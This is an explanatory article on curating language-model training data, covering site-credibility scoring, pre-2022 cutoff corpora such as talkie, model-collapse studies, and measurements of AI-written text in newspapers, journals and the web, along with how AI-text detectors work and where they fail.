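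Copy detection is also hard to use on the whole web, because the program compares sources in pairs. The bookshops made about 385,000 pairs, while the 26 million websites in Google's data would make about 338 trillion. Dong and colleagues described scaling copy detection up to billions of sources as an open problem and left it out of the Google system, which therefore counts every copy as an independent vote. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions the premature obituary of Steve Jobs, a false story that spread across several sources.

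### What Google's scores could measure

Google's researchers concentrated on a different source of error, their own software, which made far more mistakes in reading pages than the pages themselves contained. In one of their examples, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs read the eight pages and produce twelve votes for each country. Once the model estimates how reliable each program is, it identifies many of the Kenyan votes as misreadings and gives "USA" a probability of 99.5 per cent. Without this step, a site could get a low score because a program had misread it.

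The method worked well on the sites it could score. The researchers took 100 sites with scores above 0.9, checked ten statements from each by hand, and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Most of the others failed because their facts were trivial. A site about Hindi films, for example, mostly yielded statements that the films were in Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method found accurate sites that a popularity measure would have ranked low. It also put 15 popular gossip sites in the bottom half for trust, though 14 of them were in the top 15 per cent by PageRank.

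But the software extracted enough facts to score only 5.6 million of the 26 million sites. It also worked best on facts with one correct value, such as a date of birth. A legal argument or a recipe contains few such facts, so a high score is weak evidence that a site's longer texts are reliable.

### Predicting the experts' scores

A program can also learn from sites that experts have rated and then predict scores for the rest. CrediBench, the dataset from Kondrup and colleagues, provides the text of web pages and more than a billion links between sites for each month. The researchers converted up to six pages from each site into a list of numbers that represents their content. A second program produced another list from the network of links around the site, up to three links away. A small neural network then combined the two lists into a score between 0 and 1.

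They trained the network on 60 per cent of the expert-rated sites, used 20 per cent to adjust it and tested it on the remaining 20 per cent. The table gives the average difference between the predicted and expert scores for December 2024.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Give every site the average score | 0.167 |
| Ask GPT-5-mini, giving it only the site's name | 0.162 |
| An earlier method that uses links | 0.145 |
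| CrediBench, links only | 0.128 |
| CrediBench, text only | 0.118 |
| CrediBench, text and links | 0.111 |
| CrediBench, text and links over three months | 0.107 |

The researchers' main result is a fall in error from the language model's 0.162 to 0.107. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the language model did hardly better than giving every site the same score. Compared with the earlier link method, the error fell by about a quarter. The best model's largest single error was still 0.515, more than half the scale, so a developer would need to check important sites by hand.

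The researchers also trained a model to sort sites into credible and not credible, and accuracy rose from 56 per cent with the earlier link method to 85 per cent. This result is of limited use for a whitelist because the test mostly measured phishing detection rather than factual reliability. About 98 per cent of the 662,575 labelled sites came from collections for detecting phishing, in which criminals imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords, and fewer than 1 per cent came from lists about misinformation. "Credible" therefore mostly means that a site isn't a phishing site, and a genuine shop that makes false claims about vitamins could easily qualify. Detecting misinformation has little in common with detecting phishing, and a model trained only on the misinformation labels got 47.1 per cent of the full test set right, less than the 53 per cent the researchers got by giving every site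 the same label.

The article-based program from Eldifrawi and colleagues came closer to judging facts. For each article, a language model searches Google for evidence and judges whether the article is factual, mixed or misleading. It also looks for propaganda, political bias and deceptive headlines. A decision tree, which is a set of yes-or-no rules, then combines the results to rate the site's credibility as low, medium or high. On 300 sites, 100 in each class, the ratings matched Media Bias/Fact Check's for 88 per cent of sites when the program gave recent articles more weight, and 83 per cent when it didn't.

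Most of the errors came from sites with few articles. The dataset's only Fox News article was accurate and neutral, so the program rated the whole outlet highly credible, while Media Bias/Fact Check rates it low. In the test the researchers analysed, the program made no errors on sites with eight or more articles. Taking eight articles from each of 50 million sites would mean processing 400 million articles, each needing four judgements and a web search. Many sites don't publish articles.

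### Language models as raters

Asking a language model how reliable a site is, given only its name, would take far fewer resources, but the ratings are inaccurate and sometimes missing where a whitelist most needs them. In the CrediBench tests, GPT-5-mini gave no rating for 19 per cent of the queries, almost always because it had too little information about the site. Web search reduced this to 5.6 per cent. A 2025 study by Yang and Menczer, which Eldifrawi and colleagues summarise, found that larger models often gave no rating for little-known sites, while smaller ones were more likely to give wrong ratings. The models also tended to rate left-leaning outlets as more credible.

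These models have presumably learned outlets' reputations from their training text. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process both pictures and text associate news brands with different levels of credibility, and warns that someone could use this to launder content. A false story under a respected logo might get a better rating than the same story without it. Whether models give less weight to weak sources during training is a separate question.

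A model could also judge an outlet by its style. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratings of three models with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check and found patterns in the words that the models associated with credibility. If a rating depends partly on wording, someone who wants a false site on a whitelist can imitate the wording of a careful newspaper.

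Eldifrawi and colleagues avoided the problem of reputation by withholding each site's name. On 60 sites whose articles appeared after their model's release, the article-by-article program was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-5.5 working from its existing knowledge and 33 per cent for random guessing. This is good evidence that the articles contain useful information about credibility, and it shows that relying on a newer model's knowledge is a poor substitute for reading them.

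### When most sites are unreliable

Even a fairly accurate classifier can produce a bad whitelist if reliable sites are rare. Nobody knows what share of websites is reliable, but suppose it is 5 per cent. Of 50 million sites, 2.5 million would be reliable and 47.5 million would not. A classifier that is right 85 per cent of the time on both kinds would admit 2.125 million reliable sites and 7.125 million unreliable ones, so only about 23 per cent of the whitelist would be reliable.

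The result depends heavily on the assumed share:

| Assumed share of reliable sites | Share of admitted sites that are reliable |
|---|---|
| 5% | 23% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 50% | 85% |

Under CrediBench's yes-or-no labels, 46 per cent of the sites are credible, which is close to the share in the bottom row. An accuracy figure from such an even mixture can't be applied to the open web without an estimate of how common reliable sites are there.

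A developer could set a stricter threshold. If 5 per cent of sites are reliable and the classifier still admits 85 per cent of them, it would have to reject 99.5 per cent of the unreliable sites to make the whitelist 90 per cent reliable. But a stricter threshold usually excludes more reliable sites as well. A second classifier would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Admitting only sites that passed both would then raise the whitelist's reliable share from 23 to 63 per cent, but classifiers trained on the same ratings would probably make many of the same mistakes.

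These figures count sites, but a model learns from the text on them. If reliable sites publish much more than unreliable ones, the share of reliable text could be considerably higher than the share of reliable sites. It could also be lower, since a spam operation can generate millions of pages.

### Scores that depend on earlier scores

All these methods rely on somebody's earlier judgement, which makes their success partly circular. TrustRank depends on people to choose the seeds. Google's researchers got their best results by using Freebase, a public database of facts, to set the starting accuracies, but they also used Freebase to evaluate the results. When a site disagreed with Freebase about a fact that Freebase covered, the researchers normally counted the site as wrong, even if it had corrected a mistake in Freebase.

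The predictors trained on expert ratings can reproduce any blind spots in those ratings. Eldifrawi and colleagues also compared their program's judgements of articles with those of three people and found correlations between 0.82 and 0.96, which is somewhat stronger evidence than matching Media Bias/Fact Check. But the program looks for evidence through Google, so what it judges to be true depends on which pages Google ranks highly.

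The expert-rated sites are mainly news outlets, so a model that predicts their scores well may do badly on other sites, such as a plumber's blog. Testing it on news sites would not reveal this problem.

### New sites and mixed sites

New sites are a problem for any method that relies on links or reputation. Of the sites in CrediBench's November 2024 map, 19 per cent had not been in October's. Links change even faster, and only 19 per cent of all the links in the three monthly maps appeared in every one. A model trained only on October's links was 73 per cent accurate for that month, but 47.5 per cent accurate when the researchers applied it to November. A model that also used text was about 81 per cent accurate in both months. Text is therefore the better basis for rating a new site, though a few weeks of accurate articles don't show what the site will publish later.

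Even when an older site has plenty of evidence, a single score hides differences between its pages. Gyöngyi and colleagues excluded 22 sites from their test because they hosted personal pages by too many different people for a single label to fit. Google's method often gave forums low scores. It found a page on Yahoo Answers with the false claim that the actress Catherine Zeta-Jones, who was born in Wales, was from New Zealand. Rejecting the whole site would also remove its correct answers.

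Scoring each page separately would be fairer, but 74 per cent of pages in Google's data yielded fewer than five facts, which is too little evidence. The researchers therefore wrote software that could rate a site separately for each kind of fact, such as dates of birth, and combine groups of facts that were too small. With their usual settings, a page with three checkable facts takes its score from the site's other pages.

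## Admitting only text from before a date

Rating sources takes a lot of work and still leaves most of the web unrated. A cutoff date avoids this problem because a developer only needs to know when each document appeared and doesn't have to judge its quality. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so admitting only text from before December 2022 would exclude almost all of the AI-written text now on the web, including text that no detector would recognise.

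Even with perfect dates, some unwanted text would get in. Programs were writing web pages before chatbots did. In the 2010s, a Swedish academic's program, Lsjbot, added millions of short articles to the Swedish and Cebuano editions of Wikipedia. Spam, propaganda and fraudulent papers are older still. A cutoff therefore supplements rules about sources, and its value depends on how much AI-written text harms a model and whether developers can tell when a text appeared.

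### A limited supply of old text

The old steel in the comparison by Burden and colleagues is called low-background steel. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after 1945 the air carried radioactive particles from nuclear explosions, so new steel was slightly radioactive. Some of the older metal that replaced it came from sunken warships. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge researcher who works on the ethics of mathematical technology, co-wrote the article.

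The comparison is too optimistic in one respect. Radiation in the air fell after the major powers stopped testing bombs above ground, and ordinary new steel is now good enough for most instruments. AI-written text doesn't decay, and people add more of it to the web every day.

The advantage that Chiodo and his co-authors expect early developers to keep is larger for private text than for the public web, because anyone can still download Common Crawl's archives from before 2022. The article singles out companies that ran email, messaging, grammar-checking and photo-storage services before 2022, since they hold large amounts of human-made material that was never public. European competition law could in principle force such a company to share, but a newcomer would have to show that the company dominates its market, that its refusal shuts out competitors and that it has no good reason to refuse,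 such as protecting its users' privacy. These cases are slow and hard to win. Germany passed a rule on access to data in 2021, but it has yet to prove effective.

The article concedes that nobody knows how badly AI-written text will affect future models, but recommends acting as a precaution. The main technical risk it raises is model collapse.

### How models deteriorate on their own output

Model collapse is a gradual loss of information in models trained on the output of earlier models. Burden and colleagues illustrate it with hats. Suppose 1 per cent of people wear red hats and everyone else wears blue. A random sample of 20 people has an 82 per cent chance of containing no red hats (0.99 to the power of 20). A model trained on a sample without red hats will describe only blue ones, and a later model trained on those descriptions cannot recover the red ones.

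Rare facts disappear first. A sample of 1,000 documents will miss a fact that appears in one document in 1,000 about 37 per cent of the time, but will almost never miss one that appears in one document in 100.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the loss of rare items "early collapse". In "late collapse", the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. The main cause is the limited size of each sample, but errors also arise when a model is too simple for its data or learns imperfectly.

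The researchers tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement for the whole set in 64-token passages, fine-tuned the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles improved perplexity from 115 to 34. Later models, fine-tuned only on generated text, scored 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original articles in each round, the models deteriorated only slightly.

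The text itself also got worse. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a paragraph about architecture. The ninth-generation model continued the same passage with a list of jackrabbits that had black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

These results are good evidence that the mechanism is real, but the experiment differs from ordinary training. Each generation's text replaced all or most of what came before, whereas old pages on the web mostly remain when new ones appear.

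### Keeping the old text

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing training data with model-written text against adding that text to the existing data. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, errors increased with each generation of models. When the researchers added the new stories to all the existing ones, errors stayed level or fell.

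Adding data also makes the collection larger, which could have explained the result. The researchers therefore tried collections that grew at the same rate but contained only generated stories. The models still deteriorated, though more slowly, so keeping the original text mattered apart from the collection's size.

The paper also gives a mathematical explanation for a much simpler model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error. With accumulation, the newest batch is only 1/*n* of the data at generation *n*, so its noise has 1/*n* of the influence. Because error is squared, the batch adds 1/*n*² as much as the first one did. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.65, however many generations follow. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

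| Generation | New data replaces old | Only generated data, but more each time | New data added to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Accumulation did not fully protect every kind of model. In the generated pictures of faces, errors still rose slowly and details such as glasses were lost. The language models were also tiny, and their "original" stories had been written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites earlier studies in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse, so results from small experiments may not hold for large models.

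### Where the dispute stands

The disagreement is partly about what "model collapse" means. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that researchers have no agreed definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term to mean that average error keeps growing, while Shumailov and colleagues also count the loss of rare items. A model could lose rare items even if its average error did not keep growing.

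There is also confusion about how long collapse would take. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) considers a simple case in which each generation copies a random sample of the last. The expected number of generations before all variety disappears is proportional to the sample size, so with billions of documents it would take billions of generations. On that calculation, total collapse is virtually no threat today, although rare items would vanish much sooner.

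Papers from 2026 mostly agree about what happens with no real data and with a lot of it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models learn only from generated data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps them stable. The papers differ on how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1 per cent changes the outcome qualitatively, at least in a simplified mathematical setting. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, provided the other model learns only from stable sources.

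The remaining concern is that training on generated text may harm some skills and languages more than others. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a model on accumulated generated data and found signs that strong skills got stronger while weak ones got weaker, which an average score can hide. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) predicts that speakers of small languages will suffer most, because generated text can easily exceed the little real text available in those languages.

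This evidence supports keeping old text much more strongly than it supports excluding everything newer. Old text is useful even in a mixed corpus because it guarantees a minimum share that is almost entirely free of chatbot writing. If 5 trillion of a corpus's 13.7 trillion tokens date from before chatbots, that share is at least 36 per cent. A developer who wants a strict cutoff needs a further reason, such as keeping out planted text or particular knowledge, and then even small leaks of newer text matter.

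### A model meant to end in 1930

The largest test of a strict cutoff is talkie, a model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 and described in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text, about a ninetieth of what Reflection used for Beam. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, and none of it was supposed to date from after 1930. The researchers chose that year because American copyright had expired on works published through 1930.

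Talkie's developers built it to study what a model can work out for itself, such as whether one that has never read about digital computers can learn to program from a few examples. Telling an ordinary model to pretend it is 1930 would not be enough, since *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions don't reliably suppress later knowledge.

Library dates are often wrong, so the researchers also filtered the documents by their wording, using a classifier that looked for anachronisms in n-grams (short runs of words). For example, a book catalogued as 1925 that contains the phrase "Second World War" probably has the wrong date or a later addition.

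The filter worked well but let through some facts from after the cutoff date. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie gave the name Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws from the New Deal, his programme of economic reform. It could also give some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues explain that such facts can get in when a modern document carries a false date or an old book has a recent introduction or footnotes.

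Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced similar leaks to particular volumes. They trained their model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens, nearly all from Harvard Library's books, with a cutoff of 1913. An early version could still describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. The library's main date for a series can be the year its first volume appeared, here 1789, so the filter let in volumes from the 1960s or later. The model probably learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 from an annual report on American minerals that began in 1882. Both are official publications that any whitelist of credible sources would include.

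Other traces of the present are easier to spot. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, donors' notes and web addresses from their scans. A model that other developers trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes writes "Digitized by Google".

### Measuring the leaks

One test measures a model's "surprise" at a description of an event, which is higher when the model gives the words a lower probability. Levine and colleagues used nearly 5,000 descriptions from the *New York Times*. Average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, which suggests that most later history is missing from the corpus, though an average can't rule out a few leaks.

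Luo and colleagues therefore also asked several models directly about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. The conversational version of talkie gave some correct detail that was not in the question for about nine of the 1,025 events after its cutoff (0.9 per cent). It hardly ever gave the correct year as well.

This low rate probably understates the leakage. By the same lenient standard, talkie recalled only 53 per cent of the events before its cutoff, many of which its corpus must have covered repeatedly. A model can evidently be trained on text about an event and still fail to recall it when asked. Luo and colleagues add that a test of facts would not detect modern social attitudes.

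Even a low error rate can let in a lot of text. If one token in a thousand in talkie's corpus came from after 1930, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 2,600 books of 100,000 tokens each. This might not matter much to someone studying economic forecasts, but a developer trying to keep out a specific set of instructions could fail if just one of those books contained them.

### The cost of scanned text

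Text from before the computer age has to come from paper, which software often misreads. Levine and colleagues show a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which software turned "emerald green" into stray letters and symbols. In their experiments, models trained on conventional scans learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Cleaning up the scanned text with simple rules raised this to about 70 per cent.

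Newer transcription software reads difficult pages more accurately because it uses a language model to help interpret the image. But the model was trained on modern text, and Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserted modern facts into its transcriptions of old documents. They are building their own transcription system for historical text. A whitelist that includes old books and journals would have the same problem even with a cutoff of 2022, because the transcription of an old document can contain newer information.

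To see how much the old text limited talkie, the researchers trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on average. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The researchers suspect that poor scans and the range of subjects explain much of the remaining gap.

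Some of the apparent weakness also comes from the tests. Luo and colleagues took a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a scene, kept only everyday subjects such as cooking and fishing, and rewrote the questions in old-fashioned prose. The score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 per cent, while talkie's went from 51 to 52.

### Modern habits from later training

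After pretraining, talkie could only continue a text. To teach it to answer questions without modern examples, the researchers took questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. This wasn't enough to make it follow instructions well, so they had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate talkie's answers and trained talkie to produce more of the kind that rated highly. Talkie's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. They finished with practice conversations between talkie and another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6.

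After this training, an earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles, the numbered lists common on modern websites, because it had picked up the judges' preferences. A developer who applied a whitelist only to pretraining would have the same problem, since a judge trained on the whole web can pass on habits from sources the whitelist excludes.

TypewriterLM's developers were stricter. Every answer in its later training could use only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand examples. The resulting model followed instructions about as well as comparable historical models but had far less knowledge of history than talkie.

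Another approach is to use modern examples but remove those tied to a particular time. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), which describes models for economic research, used a small OpenAI model to sort training examples into "timeless" and "time-aware", and kept only the timeless ones. The model's instructions defined a time-aware text as one with facts that could become outdated. By that definition, a sentence about a feature introduced in React 18, a programming tool from 2022, counts as timeless because it will stay true, but it still leaks later information into any model with an earlier cutoff.

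Levine and colleagues planned to release a much larger successor, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but in mid-September their project page still listed it as planned. Smaller models have appeared since April, including TypewriterLM in June and the Polish models of *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), trained on text published before 1918. The supply of old text limits this approach. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens, which they expect to be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. By comparison, Beam used 13.7 trillion distinct tokens.

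### False dates and archived pages

The dating errors in these corpora were accidental, but a well-known cutoff would also give people a reason to lie about dates. This is easy on the web, because the publisher supplies an article's date and common publishing software lets a writer backdate a new post to any date. Someone who wanted to get a false claim past a 2022 cutoff could publish it today and date it 2019.

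Text files are easier to forge than paper documents because there is no paper to test. In 1983 the German magazine *Stern* published extracts from what it believed were Hitler's diaries, and laboratory tests soon found a whitener in the paper that manufacturers had not used until the 1950s. Wording can still expose a forged text file, which talkie's filter relies on, but only if the forger makes a mistake. AI-written forgeries may be easier to catch for now. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models imitate the past, found that no model fully escaped a style that language models share, and even talkie was only moderately good at matching a particular decade.

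Archived crawls offer much better protection against backdating. Common Crawl records when its crawler saved each page, so an article in its November 2021 crawl existed by then, whatever date it displays. A developer can therefore ignore displayed dates and use only copies saved before the cutoff, which excludes any page that somebody backdates today. The models in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) rely partly on historical web snapshots of this kind.

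A saved copy gives only the latest date at which a text could have appeared. If a crawler first saved a page in 2024 and the page displays a date of 2015, the text could be nine years old or brand new. Earlier crawls may have missed it, because Common Crawl never saves the whole web. A rule that requires a saved copy from before the cutoff would reject a thesis written in 2012 that a university put online in 2024. It would also reject most newly scanned books, for which a library's catalogue may be the only evidence of age.

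The developer also has to use the saved copy, since the same address may now lead to different text. Viewing an archived page in a browser is not a reliable check. In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington showed that outsiders could change how some pages appeared in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, because those pages loaded material from elsewhere when viewed. Text taken directly from the stored files is less vulnerable to this. All such evidence still requires trusting the archive's records. A cryptographic timestamp can reduce the need for that trust, but only if somebody made one at the time.

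An archive also can't show who wrote a page or whether it is true, so a date filter still admits lies that a crawler saved before the cutoff.

### Knowledge that stops

*Wieszcz-XIX* notes that most research on language models and time treats the gap between a model's training and its use as a defect. With a fixed cutoff, this gap grows every year. In December 2026, a model whose corpus ended in November 2022 would have no information about four years of medical trials, court rulings and software updates. It would also probably give outdated answers with no sign that anything had changed.

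A cutoff can even preserve errors, because corrections come after mistakes. A corpus that ended in 2022 could contain all the articles that Hindawi retracted in 2023 and none of the retractions. Developers can avoid this problem without admitting newer text by using current knowledge to filter old documents. For example, they could remove every paper that a journal has since retracted.

Supplying new facts is harder, because moving the cutoff forward would admit the AI-written text it was meant to exclude. A developer could instead let the model search for current documents when it answers a question. This wouldn't affect its training, but it would expose its answers to whatever is on the web that day. The full whitelist proposal also admits later sources if someone has verified their origin, but that would keep a model up to date only in subjects where enough publishers can prove where their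 documents came from.

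## AI-written text inside trusted publications

Publishers that already had good reputations by 2022 now print some text written by chatbots, sometimes without knowing it. A developer who admits only these publishers may therefore still collect AI-written text when gathering material from after 2022.

### Newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest count. It covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, labelled 5.2 per cent of them as AI-written and 3.9 per cent as a mixture of human and AI writing, or 9.1 per cent in total.

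Some of the researchers work for Pangram, so their checks on its detector matter. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, or 0.1 per cent. At that rate, false alarms would account for fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 articles it flagged in 2025. In a sample of articles, GPTZero, a rival detector, gave the same label as Pangram to 98 per cent of those Pangram had labelled "human" and 78 per cent of those it had labelled "AI".

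Pangram flagged AI text in 1.7 per cent of articles in newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3 per cent in smaller ones. A whitelist of national papers would therefore contain less AI text, but it would lose local reporting that nobody else publishes.

Pangram flagged 4.6 per cent of opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* for AI use, compared with 0.7 per cent of news articles. Most of the flagged writers were occasional guests, such as politicians, executives and scientists, while regular columnists hardly ever used AI. A rule that admits "credible authors" would favour many of these guests.

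AI text also reaches newspapers through quotations and press releases. Russell and colleagues describe an article in the *Calexico Chronicle* that a person apparently wrote, but which quotes a statement that seems to come from a chatbot. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports Pangram's own figure that 48 per cent of the releases on PR Newswire in June 2026 contained AI text, about double the share a year earlier. *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (Ruberry, 2026) describes more recent cases in which people credited the company's detector with exposing AI use at the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, but individual cases don't show how common such use is.

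Authors seldom tell readers that they used AI. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only seven authors disclosed it.

### Journals, peer reviews and Wikipedia

*JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal, asks authors to disclose AI use, but few do. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2 per cent of publications as of March 2025. It had flagged between 0 and 2.2 per cent a month before chatbots became popular, so false alarms could explain up to about a fifth of the later figure. The detector flagged only 40 per cent of the papers whose authors said they had used a language model, though some of them may have used it very lightly.

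Researchers can also estimate the share of AI text in a group of papers without judging any single paper. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 11 of every 1,000 AI sentences. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 sentences in this year's papers, about 20 per cent of those sentences came from AI, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate version, based on many words, to analyse 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024. Their highest estimate was about 22 per cent, in computer science. Such an estimate can help a developer decide whether to admit a journal, but not which of its papers to remove.

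A journal's AI policy is a poor guide to whether its papers contain AI-written text. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that researchers at Peking University found 76 disclosures of AI writing tool use in more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, although 70 per cent of journals had clear rules about disclosure. According to The Scientist's *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use*, journals with and without AI policies had similar shares of suspected AI text.

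Mathematicians have become much more open about using AI. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions by late November. These figures depend on authors' honesty rather than a detector's accuracy, and they count every kind of help, from finding a proof to correcting English. In August, 6 per cent of papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

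AI also writes some peer reviews. In November 2025 Pangram examined about 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and labelled 21 per cent as fully AI-written. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff found that detectors flagged more than 5 per cent of new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024. They had set the detectors to flag 1 per cent of articles from before GPT-3.5, so AI had probably written at least 4 per cent of the new ones.

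### The web as a whole

Two studies from 2026 ran the same free detector, Open Pangram, on pages from Common Crawl but got very different results. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found significant signs of AI writing on 10 per cent of English pages collected in July. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 33 per cent of English pages, and 24 per cent of pages in all languages, contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August.

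| Type of site | Pew Research Center, early 2026, English pages | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026, all languages |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Pew reported the share of pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for its errors, including the AI text it missed. A simple version of the correction is

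true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If a detector flags 20 per cent of pages, catches 72 per cent of AI text and wrongly flags 4.5 per cent of human text, the true share of AI pages is (20 − 4.5) ÷ (72 − 4.5), or about 23 per cent. To measure how often the detector wrongly flags human text, the researchers used pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2022, almost none of which could contain AI text.

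Both studies found much less AI text on university and government sites than on commercial ones. Visokay and colleagues also found less on the sites that other important sites link to most (11.6 per cent) than on the least connected ones (27.5 per cent). Choosing established sources therefore reduces AI text considerably but does not eliminate it.

A developer deciding whether to admit newer text needs a figure for recent pages alone, because the web still contains many old ones. Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing on 35 per cent of pages dated after ChatGPT's launch. Search Engine Journal cites a higher estimate from Graphite, a search-marketing firm, which judged 49.9 per cent of new English articles in early 2026 to be mainly AI-written.

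### How detectors work

Some detectors are trained classifiers, like the quality filters that developers already use. Their makers collect human and AI texts and train a neural network to tell them apart. Pangram's makers also look for human texts that the network misclassifies as AI and train it further on those. A classifier can still fail on kinds of writing that its training examples didn't include.

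Other detectors test how predictable the words are. A chatbot tends to choose likely words, so its text usually has lower perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a language model, than a person's. GPTZero also measures how much perplexity varies within a text. Binoculars, a free detector, compares a text's perplexity with how unpredictable one language model's guesses about the same text are to another model. This helps because an unusual subject raises both numbers. But people also write predictable text, especially when they have a small vocabulary, and a famous document may have low perplexity because the model has memorised it.

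The company that runs a chatbot has to add a watermark while the chatbot is writing. Before each token, the software can use a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary randomly in half, then make the model slightly favour one half. Someone with the key can later count the favoured tokens. An unwatermarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 of them, and the chance of it containing 140 or more is less than one in ten million. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu et al., 2025) describes watermarks as more explicit evidence than inference from style, but less flexible, since they require changes to the system that produces the text. Many models add no watermark, and rewriting can remove one, so a missing watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

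General-purpose models have recently become good detectors too. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a document and asked who had written it. In a collection of about 36,000 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97 per cent of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini flagged one and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram.

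### Where they make mistakes

Detectors do worse when someone asks a model to imitate a particular writer. In a test of detector versions from June 2026, Epoch AI used 495 passages that 99 authors had written before ChatGPT's release. It then had three leading models write new passages, either from a short prompt or after reading five passages by one of those authors.

| Detector | Human text flagged | AI text missed, short prompt | AI text missed, imitation | AI text missed, imitation of scientists |
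|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

The last column matters most for a whitelist of journals. Each figure there comes from only 99 passages, but all three detectors missed about a quarter of the imitations.

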